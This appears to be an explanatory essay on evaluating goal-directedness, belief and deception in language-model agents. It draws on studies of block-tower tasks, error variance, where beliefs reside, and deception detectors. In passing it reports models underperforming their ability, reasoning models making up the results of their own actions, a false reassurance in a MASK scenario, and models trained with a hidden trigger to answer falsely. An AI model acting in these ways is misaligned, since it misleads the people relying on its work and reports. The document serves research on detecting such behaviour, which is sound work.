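Suppose that towers of randomly picked blocks average 15 cm, and that the model's towers average 17 cm but would average 18 cm if it used its full ability. The model's score is then 2/3. The formula resembles the one for completeness, but it compares a model with its own best performance, so a lack of skill does not lower the score.

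Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no task involved more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating the blocks' heights was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. The models nearly always understood how to approach the tasks, and the length of the text they had to keep track of did not explain the results.

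The models may have been pursuing the stated goal half-heartedly, or fully pursuing a different one. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model whose goal is to build a tall tower in few steps may be right to measure once. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot decide between the two explanations. Either way, someone who predicted the models' behaviour from the goal in the prompt would have expected them to take more care.

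These models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because those often made up the results of their own actions. The scores may be out of date, but the method is not. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes adding information from inside the model. It compares an agent's moves around a grid with the best possible moves, and uses classifiers on the agent's internal activity to estimate where it believes things are and what it plans to do. A move that looks pointless may make sense if the agent is mistaken about where things are.

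### Steady errors and scattered ones

If a model pursues the wrong goal, its errors should follow a pattern, and an observer who works out the goal should be able to predict them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far errors do follow a pattern by giving models the same task many times. They divide the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

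Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

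An observer who has seen a few answers from the first model can predict its next mistake exactly. The second model's average error is just as large, but nobody can predict whether its next answer will be too high or too low.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repair, and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take more reasoning. But when the researchers split a model's attempts at the same question into longer and shorter ones, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although both groups were about equally accurate.

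Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Compared with smaller models' mistakes, theirs were more consistent on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. Averaging many answers reduced the variance, but someone who lets a model act in the world usually cannot rerun events and average the outcomes.

The researchers expect that future AI systems will fail on hard tasks more often through inconsistent behaviour than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. The results support this for tasks like theirs, where the right answer was clear and they believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They accept that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could become the main kind as models improve. Even then, a consistent error doesn't prove that a model has a wrong goal, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question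 every time may just have a false belief about chemistry.

### Who holds the belief?

When a model's answers are inconsistent, it is unclear what has the belief. One trained model can take part in millions of conversations at once and may reach different conclusions in them. Smolin and Wilder mention three candidates that philosophers have proposed: the trained model, the model in one particular conversation, and a role the model adopts.

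They compared the first two by having models reason about a case five times, then asking for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. If the belief belonged entirely to the trained model, the answers should not depend on which piece of reasoning came before the question, but about half of the variation in the answers to a case did. An observer could also predict a model's decisions better from answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. Even these answers gave useful predictions, though, so the conversations had something in common. The experiment used only Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, neither of which is among the strongest models.

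It seems reasonable to attribute a general leaning to the trained model and a more definite belief to each conversation. A person may also reach different conclusions about a hard case on different days. But a person usually remembers the earlier conclusion, while a model starting a new conversation normally has no access to other conversations.

### Lies, roles and reflexes

The question affects efforts to detect deception by AI. Deception, in the sense that matters most for safety, requires trying to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some result. To build a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples because labelling them requires claims about what the model believes and wants.

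A common way to test whether a model lies is to find out what it believes in one conversation, pressure it to say the opposite in another, and count the contradiction as a lie. This fails if the second prompt changes the belief. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it kept saying it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They think that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed what it believed about itself, so its statement was false but may not have been a lie.

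Other prompts seem to lead models to play a role. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all the documents were safe, but it also described its own posture and racing pulse, as a novelist might. Larger and newer models mostly said no when the researchers asked whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher when asked who would write them. If the model is writing fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone, even though the agent in the story deceives the President.

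A model can also make a false statement by reflex. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but those answers don't show that it wants Alice to believe them. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may understand what its owner will think, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it goes on whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Researchers can test a model in a similar way by changing what its listener appears to know, as long as the change doesn't also alter the model's beliefs or lead it to role-play.

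Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so knowing two helps an observer infer the third. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and then infer what it believes from what it does. But a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. In a plain conversation, its statements are also its only actions, so an observer has no other behaviour to check them against. Giving models real tasks, such as writing software, would help, but it would also add possible explanations for what they do.

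### Is it useful to talk of belief?

Despite this, Smith and colleagues still talk about beliefs. Like Dennett, they treat a system as having a belief to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. For example, a programmer may notice that a model has a false belief about which software a project uses, correct it in the prompt, and get the right result. Smolin and Wilder also defend belief as a useful abstraction. They leave open whether models really have beliefs, and accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that they do.

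Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review the reasons to doubt that language models have beliefs and goals. People readily see minds behind fluent language, much as they see faces in clouds, and better performance may strengthen this impression without justifying it. They discuss a proposal to treat a model's dialogue as role-play, so that a user can follow what the character says without supposing that anyone means it. Another proposal is to credit models only with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions. Some critics reject even that, because it could lead people to misjudge what the technology can do.

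The review also questions evidence from models' internal activity, since a classifier may find a fact there that the model never uses. Researchers can partly meet this objection by changing that activity and checking whether the behaviour changes too, as they have done with a network trained on Othello moves. The objection does not apply to Smolin and Wilder, who used only the models' answers.

The critics' worry about misjudging the technology is harder to dismiss. When we say that a person believes something, we expect them to be able to state it the other way round, act on it, and still believe it the next day when talking to different people. Language models have failed to meet each of these expectations in some of the experiments. If a strong model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30%, an observer can be fairly confident that, in the same conversation, it will accept a four-to-one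 bet that the patient has the disease. The observer should be less confident about what it will say in a new conversation, particularly if the prompt assigns it a role.
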